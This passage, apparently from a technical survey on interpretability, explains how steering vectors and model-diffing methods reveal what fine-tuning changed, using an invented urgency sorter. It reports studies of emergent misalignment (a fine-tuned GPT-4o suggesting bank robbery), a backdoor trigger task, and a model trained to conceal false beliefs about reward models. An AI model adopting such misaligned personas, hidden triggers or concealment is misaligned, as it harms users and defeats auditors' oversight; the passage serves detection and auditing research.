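Suppose, as a simplification, that the later layers turn the layer 14 activation $h$ into log odds of "urgent" as $r \cdot h + c$. In both models, the average activation is (0, 0) for routine messages and (2, 1) for urgent ones. If $r$ is (1, −2) in the base model, the two averages get the same log odds, because $2 - 2 = 0$, so urgency is decodable at layer 14 but doesn't affect the answer. If fine-tuning changes $r$ to (1, 1), the model starts using the same layer 14 representation, and the average urgent message has log odds 3 higher than the average routine one,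 which multiplies the odds by about 20.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a real case like this. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought, often with a word like "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version, one of the pairs that Tsatsos used. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and took activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these positions.

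The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, to about the same degree, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector also didn't directly make words like "wait" more likely in the output, so it probably represents something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to respond to by reconsidering.

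The direction is only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. Ward and colleagues found it active in many places where no backtracking followed, and inactive in some places where backtracking did follow. Adding random noise also increased the number of "Wait" tokens somewhat, though much less than adding the vector did. They studied one reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof.

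Evidence from pretraining also suggests that a model can represent a concept before it responds to steering. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered successive checkpoints of the model CrystalCoder towards anger. The steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, although prompts could make the model express anger earlier. Unlike in Ward's case, the anger direction itself changed around the time steering began to work, so a poor estimate of the direction at earlier checkpoints could explain part of the delay.

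Ward's design suits the sorter well. The investigator calculates an urgency vector from each model, then adds each vector to both models at layer 14 while instructing them to answer "urgent" or "routine". In an invented result, each vector raises the log odds of "urgent" by about 3 in the sorter and by 0.4 in the base model. Before concluding that the sorter has learned to use an existing representation, the investigator repeats the test with directions for anger and length and with random directions. Fine-tuning may have made the sorter's answers more sensitive to any disturbance. If so, these control directions will also have a much larger effect in the sorter than in the base model. If only the urgency vectors show this difference, the change is specific to urgency, but the investigator still has to measure how much it contributed to the 23 points gained from fine-tuning.

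## Measuring how much of the new behaviour a direction explains

An urgency vector that changes the sorter's answers might account for nearly all of the 23 points gained from fine-tuning, or for hardly any of them. Adding the direction to the base model gives one score for its contribution, and removing it from the fine-tuned model gives another.

### Two scores that can disagree

Let $S_B$ and $S_F$ be the scores of the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same test. Let $S_{B+v}$ be the base model's score with the direction added, and $S_{F-v}$ the fine-tuned model's score with it removed. Then

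$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{B+v} - S_B}{S_F - S_B}, \qquad \text{lost share} = \frac{S_F - S_{F-v}}{S_F - S_B}.$$

In an invented example, the base model answers 40% of the questions correctly and the fine-tuned model 80%, a gain of 40 points. Adding the direction raises the base model's accuracy to 70%, so the recovered share is 30/40 = 0.75. Removing it lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 65%, so the lost share is 15/40 = 0.375.

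Both results can be right, because the other changes from fine-tuning may produce some of the same behaviour as the direction. Suppose the fine-tuned model correctly answers 40 test questions that the base model gets wrong. Of these, 15 depend on the direction alone, 10 depend on the other changes alone, and either is enough for the remaining 15. Adding the direction to the base model then gains 30 questions, the 15 that depend on it alone and the 15 for which either is enough. Removing it from the fine-tuned model loses only the 15 that depend on it alone, because the other changes are still enough for the rest.

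As a single figure, one can use the average of the two effects, called the Shapley value, which is 22.5 points, or 0.56 of the 40-point gain. The same calculation gives the other changes the remaining 17.5 points. It is better to report each effect's share of the gain separately, because the average does not show the overlap.

The share lost by removing the direction can also be larger than the share gained by adding it. If those last 15 questions had needed both the direction and the other changes, adding the direction would have gained 15 points and removing it would have lost 30. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found is an extreme case, since adding it to the base model produced no backtracking.

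The two interventions should also be opposites. If fine-tuning moved the activations by $c$ along the direction on average, the investigator adds that amount to the base model's activations and subtracts it from the fine-tuned model's. Ablating the direction instead also removes whatever the base model already had along it, so the fine-tuned model can show less of the behaviour than the base model, with a lost share above 1. Ablation can also make the lost share too low, because it may leave copies of the information elsewhere. Choosing the steering strength that gives the best test score can push the recovered share above 1.

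### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case in which a direction explains much of the new behaviour is emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data produces broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning the model on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who wanted money quickly rob a bank.

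Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted the average activation of a misaligned model's harmless answers from that of its misaligned ones. They report that adding the resulting vector to the aligned model made it misaligned, and that ablating the vector made many other misaligned models more aligned. The second result suggests that different harmful datasets move a model along much the same direction. Turner and colleagues also reproduced emergent misalignment with as little as a rank-1 LoRA on one weight matrix. A rank-1 LoRA can change the matrix's output along only one direction.

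Wang, Dupré la Tour and their colleagues at OpenAI searched for features without choosing a concept in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

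The researchers picked the ten for their ability to cause misalignment, so the measured size of that effect is probably somewhat inflated. The removal test depends less on that selection. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering against the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. So the same direction can have a lost share near 1 after one kind of fine-tuning and a clearly lower one after another.

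Even a lost share near 1 doesn't prove that a change along the direction caused the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked at features whose activity fell during fine-tuning. Restoring the one that fell most, an "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. But many of the features that best reduced misalignment had a limited ability to misalign the original GPT-4o when the researchers steered against them. OpenAI's explanation is that the assistant features protect against misalignment while the misaligned personas drive it.

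A simpler possibility is that the steering pushed the model towards ordinary assistant behaviour strongly enough to override misbehaviour that had some other cause. All the steering used a fixed strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, regardless of how far fine-tuning had lowered the feature. Matching the strength to the size of that drop would help to distinguish the two explanations.

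A single misalignment score can also hide differences in what the models do. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and none matched the mixture from any single feature. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) added three times the average activation change from insecure-code training to Qwen3.5-27B. The steered model gave harmful answers at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model, but with less stray code. The two models can therefore behave differently even when the recovered share is above 1.

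Activation along the direction can also shift without any visible change in behaviour. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Both shares are undefined in that case because the gain in misalignment, which is the denominator, is zero.

### Fine-tuning that amounts to adding one vector

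Some fine-tuned models can state facts that their training data only implied, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model trained on the distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities may later be able to identify City 12345 as Tokyo. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA often produces this ability by adding nearly the same vector to every activation.

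Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. At rank 64, the adapter could have added a vector in a different direction at every token. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosines between these 40 vectors were almost always close to 1 in absolute value. Absolute cosines ignore length and sign, so this result shows that the direction was nearly constant but not whether the amount added matters.

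To test that, they replaced the LoRA with a fixed vector made from its average addition. On a task where the model had to work out that a codename stood for the function $3x + 2$, the fixed vector matched the LoRA in some early layers, but it generalised less well and its results varied more. The varying part of the addition therefore seems to contribute too.

They also trained vectors from scratch, without any LoRA, on the codenamed functions, the codenamed cities, and a set of choices in which the model always had to take the risky option or always the safe one. For the last task, they tested whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk. The trained vectors did as well as the LoRA or better on all three tasks. For the functions and cities, the vectors were "constant" only in a limited sense, because the researchers added them only at the codename.

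A trained vector may match the LoRA's score without working the way the LoRA does. When Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times, the results had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function minus that for its codename. Many different vectors can evidently produce the behaviour. The vector made by averaging what the LoRA added performed worse, but it is better evidence about the LoRA because it comes directly from the LoRA's effect on the activations.

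The averaged vector for the model that learned to choose safely was also partly readable. The ten tokens it promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

### Behaviour that depends on the input

A constant vector suits a model that should be more cautious, or more malicious, whatever the input. The sorter has to treat urgent and routine messages differently. In the simplified version of the sorter, the later layers give the log odds of "urgent" as $r \cdot h + c$. Adding $v$ to every activation gives

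$$r \cdot (h + v) + c = (r \cdot h + c) + r \cdot v.$$

The log odds rise by $r \cdot v$ for every message. Like any constant offset, this can correct a bias towards one label but leaves the AUC unchanged. The table gives invented accuracies for the 400 test messages, with 100 in each group.

| Messages | Base model | Base model plus vector | Sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and angry | 80% | 97% | 96% |
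| Urgent and calm | 40% | 75% | 84% |
| Routine and calm | 90% | 68% | 96% |
| Routine and angry | 70% | 44% | 84% |
| All | 70% | 71% | 90% |

On urgent messages alone, the vector raises the base model's accuracy from 60% to 86%. The sorter reaches 90%, so the recovered share is 0.87. On all the messages, the share is 0.05, because the vector mostly makes the base model output "urgent" more often. A test of emergent misalignment that counts only harmful answers has the same weakness as a test on urgent messages alone, because it can't show whether the steered model gives harmful answers to the same prompts as the fine-tuned model.

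The later layers of a real model are not linear, so adding a constant vector can sometimes produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained such a vector on a backdoor task, in which the model had to choose the risky option if a trigger phrase was present and the safe one otherwise. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples.

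They suggest that this works through attention. How strongly the last token attends to an earlier token $j$ depends on the product of a query $W_Q h$, computed from the last token, and a key $k_j$, computed from the earlier one. Leaving out rescaling, adding $v$ changes the product to

$$W_Q(h + v) \cdot k_j = W_Q h \cdot k_j + W_Q v \cdot k_j.$$

The additional term can be large for the trigger's key and small for every other key. The vector then makes the last token attend to the trigger whenever the trigger is present. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the base model's queries, which they call preliminary evidence for this explanation. Neither the vector nor the LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both scored below the original model on that test. The vector therefore reproduced the trained behaviour without any out-of-context reasoning.

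### Hybrid reasoning models

Solving a maths problem takes different steps at different points, so adding the same vector throughout is unlikely to explain what a reasoning model has learned. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few vectors could explain it if each was added only at certain points. Its hybrid models use the base model to generate the text and the reasoning model to select which vector to add.

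They first had the reasoning model write solutions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages, with 5 to 15 features depending on the model. Each feature stands for a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a language model named the categories from example sentences. Small autoencoders learn more consistent features across training runs than large ones. In five runs for one model, an average of 93.3% of the features had a close match in another run.

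Next, Venhoff and colleagues fed the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each position a category. They then trained one vector per category, and a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token. They added the vectors about 37% of the way through the layers.

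To solve a new problem, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs that token. Otherwise, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. The four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for good ones. The four R1-Distill models learned by supervised fine-tuning on texts from DeepSeek's R1. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two harder sets, MATH500 and Hendrycks-MATH. The table gives the recovered share for each, and the last column gives the accuracies used to calculate the MATH500 figures.

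| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | MATH500 accuracy: base, hybrid, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 |
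| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 |

The average for the ORZ models is about 76%. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, though the figures in the table average about 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, and that distillation teaches new ones.

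The 76% figure depends heavily on easy problems and small models. For the 7B and 32B models on the two harder tests, the hybrids recover only about half of the gain, and the ORZ-32B hybrid still scores 14 points below ORZ-32B on MATH500. The highest percentages come from ORZ-0.5B, which gained 9 points on MATH500. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, more than a fifth of that gain.

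Control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B show that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH500 for both models, but replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. Choosing the category at random recovered 20% to 28% of the gain. Steering at random places recovered 28% for ORZ-32B and made ORZ-1.5B worse than its base model.

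"Base models know how to reason" still somewhat overstates these results. The reasoning model processes every token the hybrid writes and identifies each place where it would have continued differently. ORZ hybrids steer only 5% to 12% of tokens, which Venhoff and colleagues take as evidence that the vectors aren't simply pushing the base model towards particular outputs. But those are the places where the base model would have departed from what a better model would write. The results show that the base model can carry out many of the steps when the reasoning model is used to determine where they belong, but determining that may be much of the skill of reasoning.

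The contrast between the two kinds of training is more convincing, because ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Both gained about the same on MATH500, but the hybrids recovered 59.8% of the gain for ORZ-32B and 14.8% for R1-Distill-32B. The reason for this difference is less certain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training the vectors may suit distilled models less well. Ward's backtracking direction, from Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, suggests another explanation. Distillation may reuse a representation the base model already has, even if the base model doesn't respond when vectors are added to it. The hybrid would then recover almost nothing, as Venhoff and colleagues found for the same pair.

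### Training a vector instead of the weights

A more direct way to compare steering with fine-tuning is to train steering vectors on the same task. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The vectors performed almost as well as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and test, and sometimes better. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases.

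The paper treats this as direct evidence that the base models could already solve the problems, assuming that a vector can only amplify what a model already contains. The results don't test that assumption, but it is plausible because a vector has only a few thousand numbers, too few to hold much new mathematics.

A similar pattern appears in image and video generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors with LoRAs that had the same number of trainable parameters. It found no reliable difference on three models that had gone through reinforcement learning. On a fourth, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain and the LoRA 69.7%. The vectors did less well at reproducing supervised fine-tuning that had taught a generator to depict a particular person. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain, less than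 a LoRA of the same size.

These results fit those of Venhoff and colleagues, but the kind of training can't be the whole explanation, because a single vector also reproduces much of emergent misalignment and out-of-context reasoning, which both arise from supervised fine-tuning. The task seems to matter too. A general disposition, or the identity of one codenamed city, is easier to capture in a single vector than a person's appearance from every angle or a teacher's way of solving problems. Reinforcement learning may also change models less, as Tsatsos's preliminary run suggests.

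Some of the strongest results for "steering" come from methods that do more than add a fixed vector. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% as many parameters, but they did so by training a small function that calculates a different addition for each activation. Their result supports steering as a substitute for fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It provides little evidence about whether one direction explains what fine-tuning did.

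Adila and colleagues also show that the two methods can't always imitate each other. Suppose a layer receives a number $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning only the weight on $F$ can produce $x + \alpha F(x)$. Steering the layer's output by an amount proportional to it produces $\beta\,(x + F(x))$. For inputs of −1 and 1, fine-tuning with $\alpha = 2$ gives −1 and 3. Steering would need $\beta = 1$ for the first output and $\beta = 1.5$ for the second, so no single $\beta$ produces both. Training the weights and the steering function together improved on the better of the two alone by up to 3.8%.

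### Checking that the behaviour arises in the same way

A high recovered share is better evidence that the direction explains the new behaviour if the steered base model gets the same questions right as the fine-tuned model. In the earlier invented example, the direction raises the base model from 40 correct answers out of 100 to 70, a recovered share of 0.75. If 12 of the 30 new correct answers are to questions that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, the steered model reproduces only 18 of the 40 correct answers that fine-tuning added, a share of 0.45.

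The investigator can also measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations along the direction on the same messages, and compare that distance with the amount added to the base model. If the vector produces the behaviour only at five times that distance, it probably works differently from fine-tuning. Adding the vector should also bring the base model's later activations closer to the fine-tuned model's if both models compute the answer in the same way.

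In the invented results reported earlier, reversing the change in the urgency direction removed 6 of the sorter's 23 points, a lost share of 0.26. If introducing that change adds 15 points to the base model, the recovered share is 0.65. The difference between the two shares suggests that fine-tuning also taught the sorter other ways to reach many of the same answers, and message length is an obvious candidate. The investigator can test it by reversing the changes along the urgency and length directions together and checking whether the loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses.

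## Searching for changes nobody suspected

Training a probe requires labelled messages, and people can't label messages for a property they haven't thought of. Suppose the company sells a card reader called the Tilo, which had a serious fault during the months when the training messages were written. Staff marked 85% of the messages about it as urgent, and the sorter learned to treat the name itself as a sign of urgency. The company has since fixed the fault, but the sorter still sends even questions about the Tilo's colour to the front of the queue. Probes for urgency, anger and length would not reveal this, and the 400 test messages may hardly mention the product.

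Even if an investigator probes both models for hundreds of concepts, the probes cover only concepts that somebody thought to test. In model diffing, researchers instead start from the difference between the two models and then work out what it represents. They have tried this with activations, output scores and weights.

### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

The offset, the part of the change that all inputs share, got in the way when the aim was to compare urgency in the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use it as a search tool, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they record the activations of the first five tokens and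 average the difference at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{F}(x_n) - h_j^{B}(x_n)\big).$$

Averaging over so many different texts removes most of what depends on any particular text and leaves roughly what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

Two methods can turn this vector into words. The logit lens treats $\bar\delta_j$ as if it were a final activation, applies the usual rescaling, takes the dot product of the result with every token's vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope, which gave better results, uses the model itself to decode the vector. Its prompt lists a few words, each followed by a copy of itself, and ends with a placeholder. The researchers put a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ in the placeholder's position, and the model continues the pattern by producing a word that fits the vector.

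They also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers 20 everyday requests. An automatic search finds the largest multiple of the vector that keeps the answers coherent. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

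### The test on 33 models

A person who already knows that a model was fine-tuned to favor cats will easily see cats in a list of tokens. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning without hints about its subject. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents received only the models' ordinary answers and could also send prompts.

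Of the 33 test models, 20 had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on harmful advice, six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one was the cat-loving model. A second language model compared each description with the truth and scored it from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, a description that only named the topic scored 2, and higher scores required specific facts, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees.

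| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably counts individual runs.)

The lens helped a great deal, since an agent that saw its results and sent no prompts did far better than one that sent 50. But the 91% rate is only for finding the broad subject. For 70% of the models, the best agent still scored below 4, so it missed much of what they had learned. Knowing the broad subject is useful to an auditor who receives a model from somebody else, but less useful to the company, which already knows that it trained the sorter on customer messages.

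### Overfitting and the effect of mixing in other data

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training error by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's projection onto $\bar\delta$ with the base model's projection for the same text.

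If the explanation is right, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Qwen and Llama got better at predicting ordinary text, but Gemma got slightly worse, and replacing control directions in Gemma did about as much harm. The results support the explanation for Qwen and Llama but are unclear for Gemma.

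Overfitting of this kind should weaken when the training data is more varied, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added different amounts of web text. One web text for every ten documents made the traces much fainter. At equal amounts, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the baseline, but belief in the false facts declined too, so the traces may have faded partly because the model had learned less. Belief declined less in the other two models.

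Broad fine-tuning leaves much less to find. Chat training produced few readable traces or none, and adapting models to a professional field produced faint ones. Traces of narrow fine-tuning can even obscure those of chat training. In one experiment, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained models, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent was about as good at identifying the false facts as before. Minder and colleagues conclude that the usual test models poorly represent ordinary post-training, and they advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as the training goal allows.

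This also limits what we can learn from the 91% about other search methods. A method that detects training on cakes when a model was trained on nothing else may fail on a model with fifty new habits, each learned from a small part of its data.

The sorter's training was also narrow, so the lens would probably produce words like "customer" and "urgent" but be unlikely to reveal the Tilo. Suppose the product's name shifts an activation by 10 units and appears in one web text in 10,000 (both figures are invented). The average shift across web texts is then 0.001. If the investigator instead uses the company's own messages, 4% of which mention the Tilo, and reads the activation at the end of each message, the average shift is 0.4, which is still small compared with an offset that affects every message.

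### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can pick up changes that affect only a few inputs, because it describes each activation separately instead of averaging them first. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same token of the same text. A single list of feature strengths $z$ has to account for both activations, but every feature has a separate direction in each model. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe,

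$$z = f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^B h^B + W_e^F h^F\big)\Big), \qquad \hat h^B = W_d^B z, \qquad \hat h^F = W_d^F z,$$

where $f$ keeps only the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the total reconstruction error,

$$\lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lVert h^F - \hat h^F \rVert^2.$$

If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i^B$ in the base model and $d_i^F$ in the fine-tuned model, the relative length

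$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^F \rVert}{\lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^F \rVert}$$

suggests where the feature belongs. A value near 0.5 means that both models have it, and a value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model does. A feature that is active on messages about the Tilo, with $R_i$ near 1, would be just the sort of discovery the investigator hopes for.

Unfortunately, $R_i$ can be near 1 for a feature that both models have. Early crosscoders kept $z$ sparse with a penalty that grew with the strength of each feature and the length of its directions. Kassem and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Minder, which linked this kind of penalty to two errors. One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature of strength 1 really contributes a vector of length $b$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length $d$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length, training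 minimises

$$(b - d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

which gives $d = b - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and let the true lengths be 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0 and 0.5, so $R_i$ is 1 and the feature looks new, although the base model has it at half the strength.

The other error is decoupling, where the dictionary uses a different feature for the same concept in each model, so each feature appears to exist in only one model. A simple check is to project the base model's activations onto the supposedly new direction. If the projection separates messages about the Tilo from the rest, fine-tuning did not create the representation.

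Keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, as $f$ does, removes the penalty on length but favors features that both models use all the time. Those features reduce the reconstruction error most, so they take up nearly all the places, and a feature that matters on one message in 25 may never get one. Kassem and colleagues report that standard crosscoders consistently fail on narrow fine-tuning for this reason.

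Their Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 80% of the dictionary for changes and adds a term to the loss that only those features can reduce:

$$\big\lVert (h^F - h^B) - (W_d^F - W_d^B)\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features, with zeros for the shared ones. The training data also includes texts that bring out the difference between the models. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every resulting text through both models.

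Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models by examining the three reserved features with the most extreme relative lengths. In a model that had learned false claims about a vote on abortion in Kansas, one of these features was most active on words such as "Kansas", "abortion" and "turnout". In the cat-loving model, one feature combined cats with numbers and another responded to numbers alone. Steering with the features changed behaviour in the expected ways. They report that the method beats earlier ones based on sparse autoencoders and matches the Activation Difference Lens, without needing an agent to question the models.

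Matching the lens on these models is a modest achievement for the crosscoder, because the models come from the same narrow families whose traces Minder and colleagues found unrealistically strong. The reason to use a crosscoder is to find changes that an average would hide, and these tests contain few of them. It also takes more compute than averaging, since training used about 200 million tokens for each comparison.

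Both methods can also miss a change if they examine the wrong layer. If the company applied LoRA only to layers 15 to 28, the lens and the crosscoder would find nothing at layer 14.

### Comparing output scores

Whichever layer fine-tuning changed, it can affect the model's answers only by changing the scores of the next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore compare these scores directly. A model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_v$, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For a context $x$, they calculate

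$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^F(x) - \ell_v^B(x).$$

With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then returns the 100 tokens that appear in the most lists.

This can reveal changes too small to notice in the model's answers. Suppose the base model gives "cake" a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "The weather today is", and fine-tuning raises its logit by 3 while the other logits stay about the same (invented figures). The probability rises about 20-fold, to 1 in 5,000. Someone chatting with the model would practically never see "cake" there, but the word may well be near the top of the list.

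Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained with zero to two web texts per document. They used the same kind of agent and scoring as Minder and colleagues. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent that received them scored higher. This was true even for the mixtures on which the lens had stopped working, so data mixing hides a narrow training goal from the lens without removing it from the model.

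Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then trained to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. These matched false beliefs that reward models penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin, and reward recipes with chocolate and mentions of an element's atomic number. The researchers could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

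They made these connections while looking at the list of beliefs. "Chocolate" is too specific to be a coincidence, but they also count "math" and "Tech", which would fit something on almost any list of 52 topics. Matching the same tokens against 52 beliefs that the model had never learned would show how many connections arise by chance. An auditor who sees only "chocolate" has a good reason to ask the model about recipes, but still has to find out what it learned about them.

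The results also depend on which texts the method is run on. On Spanish and multilingual texts, it produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. On school maths problems, it revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An investigator should therefore run it on several collections, including texts like those the model will process in use.

If fine-tuning taught several things, a single list mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues build a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep only the largest increases, and approximate it as

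$$M \approx WH,$$

where neither $W$ nor $H$ contains negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the weight of each group in each context. They tried this on a model with false beliefs about both cake baking and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had set out to teach the model capital letters, so this is a small but real example of an unsuspected change.

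Kocher and colleagues also describe a method by Aranguri and McGrath that amplifies the difference in logits while the model writes, instead of listing it. This makes rare behaviours more common, but a weakly promoted word may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before the word appears.

### What the success of output scores means

Diff Mining and the lens differ in more than the source of their data, so Diff Mining's results don't show that looking inside the model adds nothing to a search. Diff Mining used up to 30 positions per text, while the lens used five. Diff Mining also ranks the changes in each context before combining the lists, whereas the lens averages first. If fine-tuning raised the score of "cake" by 4 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 4 in the other half, the average change would be zero, yet "cake" might appear in half of the lists. Kocher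 and colleagues point out that one could apply the same counting to words decoded from intermediate layers. That experiment would show how much of Diff Mining's advantage comes from using output scores.

Logits also contain much more information than a conversation does. Diff Mining needs the logits of all tokens, from both models, on identical text, but many chat services return only the words. In Minder and colleagues' test, the agents that could only chat with the models did by far the worst, which favours access to the full logits over ordinary questioning.

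The sorter needs a different version of the method because it only ever writes two words. "Urgent" and "routine" would top the list, and the Tilo might not appear at all, since the sorter never had to write its name. The investigator can instead rank the messages. For each of the 20,000 old messages $x$, one calculates how much fine-tuning raised the log odds of "urgent":

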